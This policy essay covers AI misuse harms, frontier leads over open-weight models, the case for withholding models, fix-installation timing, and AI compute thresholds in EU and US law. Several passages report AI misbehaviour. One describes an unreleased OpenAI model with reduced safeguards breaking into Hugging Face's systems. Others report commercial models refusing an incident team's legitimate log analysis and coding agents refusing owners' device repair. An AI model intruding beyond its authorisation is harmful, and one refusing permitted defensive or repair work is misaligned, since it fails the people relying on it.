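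Puri cites a very different figure reported by SlashNext, a company that sells phishing protection. The increase was 1,265% between October 2022 and September 2023. The FBI's numbers depend on what people report and SlashNext's on what it detects, so neither directly measures how much AI contributed.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda published their paper in January 2025, and the interviews with scam workers suggest criminals were adopting AI faster than the phishing figures implied. But the interviews also support their point about attackers' behaviour. Managers told the workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, and most of the workers used a VPN to reach ChatGPT. An open-weight model on their own computers would have kept the conversations private, but the workers described relying on ChatGPT, so criminals evidently don't always choose the model a security researcher would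 expect.

### Widespread harms and catastrophic ones

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of roughly $33,000 for each of about 147,000 victims, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite. The figures include fraud committed without AI, but they show how much total damage a type of crime can do even when no single case is a catastrophe.

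| Harm | Models in the cases above | How common is it? | Could one incident be catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and romance scams | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Widespread | Unlikely, though total losses are huge |
| Fake sexual images | pix2pix, Stable Diffusion | Widespread | No, but it can devastate a victim |
| Harm from companion chatbots | Character.AI's own models | Unknown | No, but it can contribute to a death |
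| Faulty decisions and actions | Whisper, 7-billion-parameter CV screeners, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Probably common | Unlikely, though one system can affect many people |
| Malware that calls a small model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gpt-oss-20b | Few known cases | Possibly, but mainly because of the attackers' own skill |
| Political persuasion | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 | Strong effects in experiments, little evidence of mass effects | Possibly, in a very close election |

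Biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks are the clearest ways a single incident could cause a catastrophe, and both demand much more than fluent writing or a convincing picture. Political persuasion is harder to classify. Velez and colleagues estimate that their covert chatbot would have moved a vote on basic income by about one percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero. A shift that size, if real, could decide a close election if it reached most voters. Reaching them would require controlling a chatbot that millions of people already use, which downloading a small model doesn't provide.

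## How much does a lead of a few months matter?

A lead of a few months matters most when the aim is to stay ahead of someone else. When a harm requires only a fixed level of ability, the lead mainly gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders had about four to seven months between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of open-weight models that could do similar work. They found a great many flaws in that time, but installing the fixes has been slower and riskier than finding the flaws.

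### Abilities that only the leaders have

The strongest evidence that the lead may be growing comes from inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

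Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public evidence. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

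METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI's help with research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers no, based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval. AI seems to be speeding up researchers' work without replacing them.

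Readers can't check METR's central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic has methods that its rivals would find valuable and can't easily copy.

The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone would be consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

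Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest that a general index can also hide large differences between leading models. The first round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when graded by the standards Epoch applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two models roughly tie on the ECI.

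Even the leading models fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people. If models reach the employee standard, the leaders will probably get there first, and businesses will have a reason to pay more for them.

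Some results have so far come only from a leading laboratory's model. In November, a research system built by PSI proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum speedups, quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that the system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and had the proof by its third day. A cheaper model might have managed it too, but nobody has shown that one can. Everyone can use a proof once it is public, but a company or government that made a discovery with military or commercial value could keep it secret.

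### Why being ahead can matter in itself

In AI research, a lead could help produce a larger one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the overall pace requires speeding up researchers much more than twofold. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If each normally supplied half of it and compute kept growing at its usual rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

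Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so tripling the speed of their work wouldn't triple their discoveries. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra uses a two- to threefold speed-up in methods, which gives four- to ninefold for labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold.

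That tenfold figure is very uncertain. If better models keep increasing it, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period. But the experiments still need computing power, and AI hasn't yet done the most important work by itself.

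If a follower starts four months behind and keeps improving at the old pace while the leader doubles its own, then after a year the follower will be at a level the leader passed eight months earlier. The lag may be growing like this for unreleased models, but it hasn't clearly done so for released ones, since Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag has grown only slightly. Followers can use the leaders' released models in their own research, and they may have sped up too.

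In war, an army's capability matters relative to its opponent's, so an army whose AI finds flaws in enemy networks faster may win an exchange even if the enemy's AI would have led the world a year before. Such an advantage can disappear quickly. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the example of cheap drones, which helped Ukraine defend itself against a larger army until both sides had them and the advantage eroded. Armed forces usually take years to adopt new equipment, so they may waste much of a six-month lead in models. A lead can be dangerous even if nobody uses it, because a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to sabotage the rival's data centres first.

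A lead also gives power to the company that controls the model. The company decides who may use its best system, on what terms, and whose problems it solves first. It can devote far more computing power to the model than its customers can. Governments have noticed that they depend on these companies, and an American national-security memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to make sure that vendors can't unilaterally disable or substantially change military and intelligence systems. Open-weight models give customers an alternative, but a model that is six months behind may be a poor substitute in a contest.

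### A lead as time to prepare

When a harm requires only a fixed level of ability, cheaper models reach that level some time after frontier models do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts the danger but thinks such a policy can't last, because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability keeps falling even as the cost of building the best model rises.

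Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that even real nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and sometimes military confrontation.

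Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, for instance by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting the ability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it. Toner thinks laboratory uplift trials are useful for this reason.

The preparations needn't involve AI. Toner's examples for computer security include helping power and water companies rework their defences, building the best models into security software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and developing broader vaccines.

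Only some of these preparations can be finished in a few months. A government can buy masks in six months, but a universal flu vaccine is likely to take many years. Toner wrote that an ability often takes only a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip. Epoch's estimates suggest it takes about a year or less, and large open-weight models catch up with the frontier even sooner. For biology, most of the preparation has to start well before the first dangerous model appears.

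Some people object that the buffer never ends, because the newest model can always defend against older ones. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases, but it fails when defenders are slow to use the newest model or need something a model can't supply, such as a vaccine factory. Toner also warns that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. The buffer argument also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, which could be dangerous before anyone else has copied them.

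### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic tried something close to this strategy with Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before others had similar tools. Anthropic warned in the announcement that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe.

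Defenders also learned to use the models better. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* describes an Anthropic experiment that used Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 on 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21 flaws, while agents that shared information found 266. The second group used about four times as many tokens in total, but a third as many per flaw.

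On 14 July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-assisted reports of flaws, ranks them by importance and passes them to the government and companies that need them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws. A clearinghouse can help sort reports, but somebody still has to write each fix, test it and install it on every affected machine.

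Linford (2026) reports in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that bank executives and the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. Testing a fix before installing it reduces the risk of breaking an organisation's own systems, but if the testing takes a month, the organisation is exposed for that month.

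In October, which some people called "Black October", a wave of critical flaws became public, including PHP2Shell and flaws in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and share code. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency response teams were under strain, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. That is partly right, since a flaw usually becomes public because someone has found it and wants it fixed. But publication also helps attackers. GLM-5.3 built each of its Firefox attacks from public fixes in two days or less.

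Anthropic still restricts some releases. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November the company made Fable 5.2 available to all paying customers but kept Mythos 5.2, the version without the same safeguards, for vetted groups.

The buffer never covered every kind of attack. Albert Ziegler of XBOW told CyberScoop in August that cheaper models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, had become good enough to be worth using, whereas six months earlier they would have got lost in a long task. Users can now afford to run them for longer than a frontier model, and they sometimes outperform it.

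### Would an open-weight Mythos have been fine?

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert thought the existing rise in cyber incidents would have sped up, but without a sudden change. The main evidence was GLM-5.3, which had reached the ability that people feared in Mythos. Its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed.

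Some data support this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch AI figures from early October that show cyber incidents flat since the release of Fable 5 in June. However, incident counts can lag behind attacks because victims often take months to notice or report a break-in.

Critics told Lambert that people worried about frontier AI had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert responded by quoting two of their predictions from April. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in essentially all software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's prediction more reasonable and says the chaos has so far been confined to organisations that run large digital services.

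By 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it" and less comfortable with the word "fine". Lambert conceded that some of the people who had warned of a new era of instability deserved more credit. The software industry faced an expensive change in how it works, and "fine" understated this for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. Lambert distinguished technology companies having to work extra hard, which had happened, from public infrastructure failing, which had not.

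Lambert's second thoughts don't address one weakness in the argument. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent four months using Mythos Preview and other strong models to look for flaws. If Mythos had been released with open weights in April, attackers would have started at the same time as defenders. A quiet September could therefore mean that Mythos was never very dangerous or that Project Glasswing worked. Knowing how many flaws Glasswing's partners fixed before August, and whether criminals tried to exploit the rest, would help decide between these explanations.

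The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October doesn't settle the question either. The FBI blamed North Korea, and Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. A skilled state group could probably have done much of this without an open-weight model. Lambert also warns that cryptocurrency companies are a poor guide to new dangers because they have a long history of thefts.

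So far, events favour Lambert on the size of the damage. They say much less about whether the delay was unnecessary.

### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey bases a mathematical model on this point. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. Many defenders, such as small software projects and hospitals, can't easily do any of these. Opportunistic attackers usually have the fewest alternatives.

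The model assumes that each group has a constant chance per year of finding an adequate substitute. Withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over excluded defenders exactly when the attackers' rate is higher. For a group with rate λ, releasing the weights today raises its chance of having the ability at time t by:

increase = e^(−λt)

The table applies this to Commey's illustrative rates, 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, after one year.

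| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Increase from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 12.6 months | 61% | 39 points |
| Excluded defenders | 17 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Close to zero | Nearly 100 points |

With these numbers, release helps excluded defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but helps opportunistic attackers most. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how much damage each group of attackers would do and how much protection the defenders would provide. It also depends on the risk of lasting harm, since nobody can recall published weights.

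Commey compares four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access before a public release in 31.3%, keeping the model permanently under the developer's control in 18.3%, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions, so they aren't the chances that each policy is right. The share for permanent control rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the ranges and fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed them.

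Control does best when opportunistic attackers would do a lot of damage and sophisticated ones would struggle to find a substitute. Early access for defenders does best when misuse is a serious threat but wide use by defenders is also valuable. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding the model doesn't slow that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding can still be justified if it prevents enough opportunistic crime.

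An incident in July shows how restrictions can slow defenders. An AI agent broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. The response team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, but the commercial frontier models it tried first refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. OpenAI later identified the main intruder as one of its unreleased research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards, so keeping the model private had not prevented the attack.

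Restrictions can also affect ordinary device owners. *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents began refusing to help people reverse-engineer their own devices.

Commey models each group's search for a substitute as independent and acknowledges that this leaves out shocks that affect everyone at once. Such a shock ended the lead in 2026, when Z.ai and then Moonshot published their weights and sophisticated attackers, opportunists and defenders all gained access on the same day. A company that withholds its own model can't control when others release theirs, so the most useful question is often how much protection defenders can put in place before then.

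### A six-month lead and the time needed to install fixes

Suppose that a laboratory finds a serious flaw with a new model and the software's maker issues a fix at once. Equally capable open-weight models will arrive in six months. Each month, a constant share of the organisations that haven't yet installed the fix do so. Commey's formula then gives the chance that an organisation installs it in time:

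chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × lead))

Here μ is the rate at which organisations install the fix, and λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute before the open-weight models arrive. If no attacker finds one early, λ is zero. The installation times in the table are assumptions. A well-run technology company might take a month, and a factory that can rarely stop its machines might take a year.

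| Average time to install | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 6-month lead, if attackers find a substitute in a year on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 3 months | 63% | 86% | 98% | 73% |
| 12 months | 22% | 39% | 63% | 32% |

A six-month lead protects nearly all the fast organisations and fewer than half of the slow ones. In the middle row, 14% remain exposed, or about 1,350 out of 10,000, which is enough for a criminal who can scan the internet for victims. If finding the flaw and writing the fix take the first two months, organisations have only four months to install it, and the protected share in that row falls from 86% to 74%.

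Among the slowest organisations, doubling the lead to a year would raise the protected share from 39% to 63%. Cutting their average installation time from twelve months to three would raise that share to 86% with no extra lead. Money spent on testing and installing fixes may therefore achieve more than a longer lead, especially since no single developer can guarantee one.

The example covers one flaw, and new models keep finding more. Attackers can also learn from each fix where to look, so an organisation that takes three months to install it can be in danger long before the six months are over. But skipping the tests to save time can cause the kind of outage that the banks described to Congress.

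## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

Training compute is a fairly good guide to which developers will reach a dangerous ability first, but a poor guide to which models will have that ability a year or two later. GPT-4, from 2023, is above the European Union's compute threshold, while Kimi K2.5, a much more capable open-weight model from 2026, is probably below it. Lawmakers mostly wanted these thresholds to identify the most advanced models, so missing a cheaper model isn't necessarily a failure, but it becomes one if no other rule covers the models that catch up.

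### The thresholds in European and American law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model this way if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it sets no revenue condition. The 2026 amendments delayed other parts of the Act but did not change this threshold, and National Law Review reports that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

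A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their use of chips well ahead, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate of training compute before the main training run begins. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

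The Act allows for the compute threshold to be wrong in either direction. A developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, though the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

American state laws set the threshold ten times higher and add a test of company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. From 2027, a state department will recommend updates to these definitions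 every year, but only the legislature can change them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute spending. Later amendments kept the operations threshold but replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue test. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers above the revenue limit must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

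President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU has no separate threshold for biological models. Its guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, images or video, so a DNA model such as Evo 2 would probably fall outside the rules altogether.

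### Why regulators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter. It argues that regulators need a quick way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine what precautions the developer must take.

Compute suits this purpose partly because a developer can work it out in advance. For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, the Commission's guidelines give an approximate formula:

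training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the EU threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. At the speed the EU guidelines assume for an Nvidia H100 chip, this would occupy 2,600 chips for 90 days. A company that rents out chips can confirm the amount of compute without learning how the developer trained the model. The guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, which is precise enough when the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold every year.

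Training runs that use more compute also cost more. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that a run at the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Universities and most start-ups can't afford that, so they avoid the extra duties without having to prove that their models are safe.

Heim and Koessler add that training compute is hard to game. With a given training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable, and presumably less dangerous, model. A capability test is easier to game, because a developer can lower the score by putting little effort into elicitation.

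Another reason to test the models with the largest training runs first is that their abilities may be hard to predict. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, points out that new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. But regulators often care about all-or-nothing results, since an attack either works or fails.

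### The same ability for less compute

Dean Ball argued against these thresholds in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He compares them with American banking law, which regulates banks more strictly once they pass a certain size. Banks generally want to grow anyway, but compute is a cost that AI developers would try to reduce even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball later wrote a Carnegie paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan that proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of particular models.

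Heim and Koessler regard better methods as gradual progress rather than evasion. That fairly describes what developers do, but a model below the threshold is equally dangerous whether its developer was avoiding the law or saving money.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises a similar critique by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research laboratory at the time. Cohere sells language models to businesses, so it has an interest in where governments set the threshold. The paper's examples include Falcon 180B, which did worse than Llama-3 8B. That example compares the models by number of parameters, but small models often train on more text. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Even so, by the formula above, Llama took only about a fifth as much compute.

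Hooker's broader objection is that compute predicts ability imperfectly, and ability predicts risk imperfectly, since risk also depends on safeguards and on how people use the model. Doctors use a birth-weight threshold to decide which babies need extra care because they have good evidence of how birth weight relates to health, but nobody has comparable evidence that danger begins at 10^25 FLOP.

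### GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5

Epoch AI estimates that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the EU threshold. It scores 126 on the ECI. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 148. The newer model used less than a third of the compute and scores 22 points higher. If a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, as it roughly did when the index launched, Kimi K2.5 can handle tasks about twenty times as long as GPT-4 can.

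The table adds some other models from the same data.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 | No | No |
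| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5 is clearly more capable than GPT-4, since the 90% intervals for their scores don't overlap (145.1 to 154.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 121.5 to 134.0 for GPT-4). The compute figures are less certain. Epoch labels both "Likely", one step below "Confident", and Kimi K2.5 would exceed the EU threshold if its true figure were 1.7 times the estimate. Epoch also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by AI models), some of which the EU counts, so Moonshot's official total could be higher than Epoch's estimate.

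But the general pattern holds without Kimi K2.5. Epoch rates its compute estimate for gpt-oss-120b, which is about half the EU threshold, as "Confident". Even the bottom of that model's ECI interval is above the top of GPT-4's.

The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are only "Speculative". If they are roughly right, Grok 4 took 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 to reach about the same score. GPT-5 was the highest-scoring model when OpenAI released it, yet it would have been below the 10^26 threshold that California adopted the following month. A compute threshold can therefore miss frontier models as well as cheaper ones.

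Newer open-weight models use more compute. For a mixture of experts, the formula counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token, which is 104 billion for Kimi K3. A model of that size passes the EU threshold after 16 trillion training tokens and California's after 160 trillion. The largest training set among the examples in the Commission's guidelines has 36 trillion tokens. Training Kimi K3 on that many tokens would have taken about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and well below the American ones.

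### What the count leaves out

When the EU drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training used 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to an essay that Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind. Ranking models by their total training operations was reasonable then. Developers have since found other uses of compute that improve a model more per operation, and some of these are not counted in that total.

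Training a model to reason step by step can raise its scores with relatively little extra compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. If o1 started from GPT-4o, as Epoch thinks likely, the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training. Using that compute to extend the initial training would hardly have changed the score.

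In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only compute from the first stage of training, because later stages usually added about 1% and never more than about 14% in the cases they knew. That advice is now outdated. Epoch found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reasoning training, and it matched Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks that K3 was never known to complete. The EU and California include later training, but they give its operations the same weight as those in the first stage.

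The Commission's guidelines leave a larger gap in how they treat distillation. They count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including any answers the developer throws away, but not the compute used to train the stronger model that generated the data.

Suppose a developer buys 100 billion tokens of answers from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Generating text takes about a third as many operations per token as training on it, so producing the answers takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That adds 0.2% of the EU threshold to the developer's total. Training the model that generated the answers may have taken 10^26 FLOP, but none of that compute counts toward the developer's total.

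The guidelines also exclude reward models, which grade another model's answers during training. Epoch and its co-authors note that OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Training totals also can't include the compute users later devote to long reasoning, repeated attempts or a better scaffold. The developer doesn't know that amount before release, and with an open-weight model it may never know.

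### Moving the threshold

If the same ability needs less compute each year, lowering the threshold is only a partial solution. A limit of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would cover every model in the table but miss many smaller ones. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which runs on a home graphics card and scores 145 on the ECI, uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of GPT-4's total.

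The threshold would also have to keep falling to cover the same level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would need to reach 10^23 after a little over four years at the slow end of that range, or about 13 months at the fast end. But 10^23 FLOP is typical of a model with only a billion parameters, and the guidelines begin to treat models as general-purpose at that level. Almost every developer of a language model would then have duties meant for a handful of companies.

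Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt the development of advanced AI. This erosion is even more serious for a ban on large training runs. If a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have nothing practical to monitor. Barnett therefore thinks a lasting ban would also require restrictions on research that makes training more efficient.

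Political pressure in Europe has gone the other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies. Independent experts who helped draft the EU's code of practice also want it raised, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

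A higher threshold would let the Commission's staff concentrate on the leading models. It would also exclude Kimi K3, if the estimate above is about right. Ball thought that neither raising the threshold nor keeping it fixed would work. Raising it leaves only the largest companies under the rules while others reach the same abilities with less compute, and keeping it fixed eventually brings in much of the industry. Heim and Koessler accept that there is reason to lower the threshold if methods improve, or to raise it if evidence shows that the models above it are fairly harmless or that society has become better at coping with attacks.

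### Counting distillation

New York's legislature tried to deal with distillation directly. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. A rule like this covers a small model because its abilities came from a frontier model, even if its own training was cheap.

Such a rule would be easiest to enforce against companies that distil their own models, such as those that sell a small version of a closed model, because they know exactly which model they used and how much compute it took. But these developers already apply filters and account bans to those small versions. The EU may also cover some of them already, since its guidelines generally treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model.

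The rule would work less well for an open-weight developer that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. The developer has reasons to hide this, and it wouldn't know how much compute its rival had used. Text written by AI models is also common on the public internet, so a developer may train on some without intending to. The rule would also miss a model that became efficient in other ways.

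Adding the stronger model's entire training compute to the student's total would cover too many models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute, but a student can also be a tiny model that learns only to sort customers' emails. Counting a share of the teacher's compute would be fairer, but nobody knows how to calculate the right share. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods, and conclude that it tracks risk more closely but is much harder to measure. Someone has to test the resulting models to find out how much compute a new method saves, and a regulator might as well use those test results instead.

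### A threshold relative to the largest training run

A government could instead set the threshold as a percentage of the largest training run so far. It then wouldn't have to choose a new number every year, and the rule would always apply to roughly the same kind of company.

The table shows how such a rule might have worked in early 2026, with Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the largest run. A threshold at 10% of that would cover GPT-5 and Grok 4 but none of the others. A 1% threshold would also cover GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, barely, Kimi K2.5, but would narrowly miss gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2. Since the figure for Grok 4 is speculative, the real threshold could easily be several times higher or lower. Regulators would need reliable figures from every leading developer, including those abroad. A company could also start a training run without knowing whether a rival's larger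 run would exempt it.

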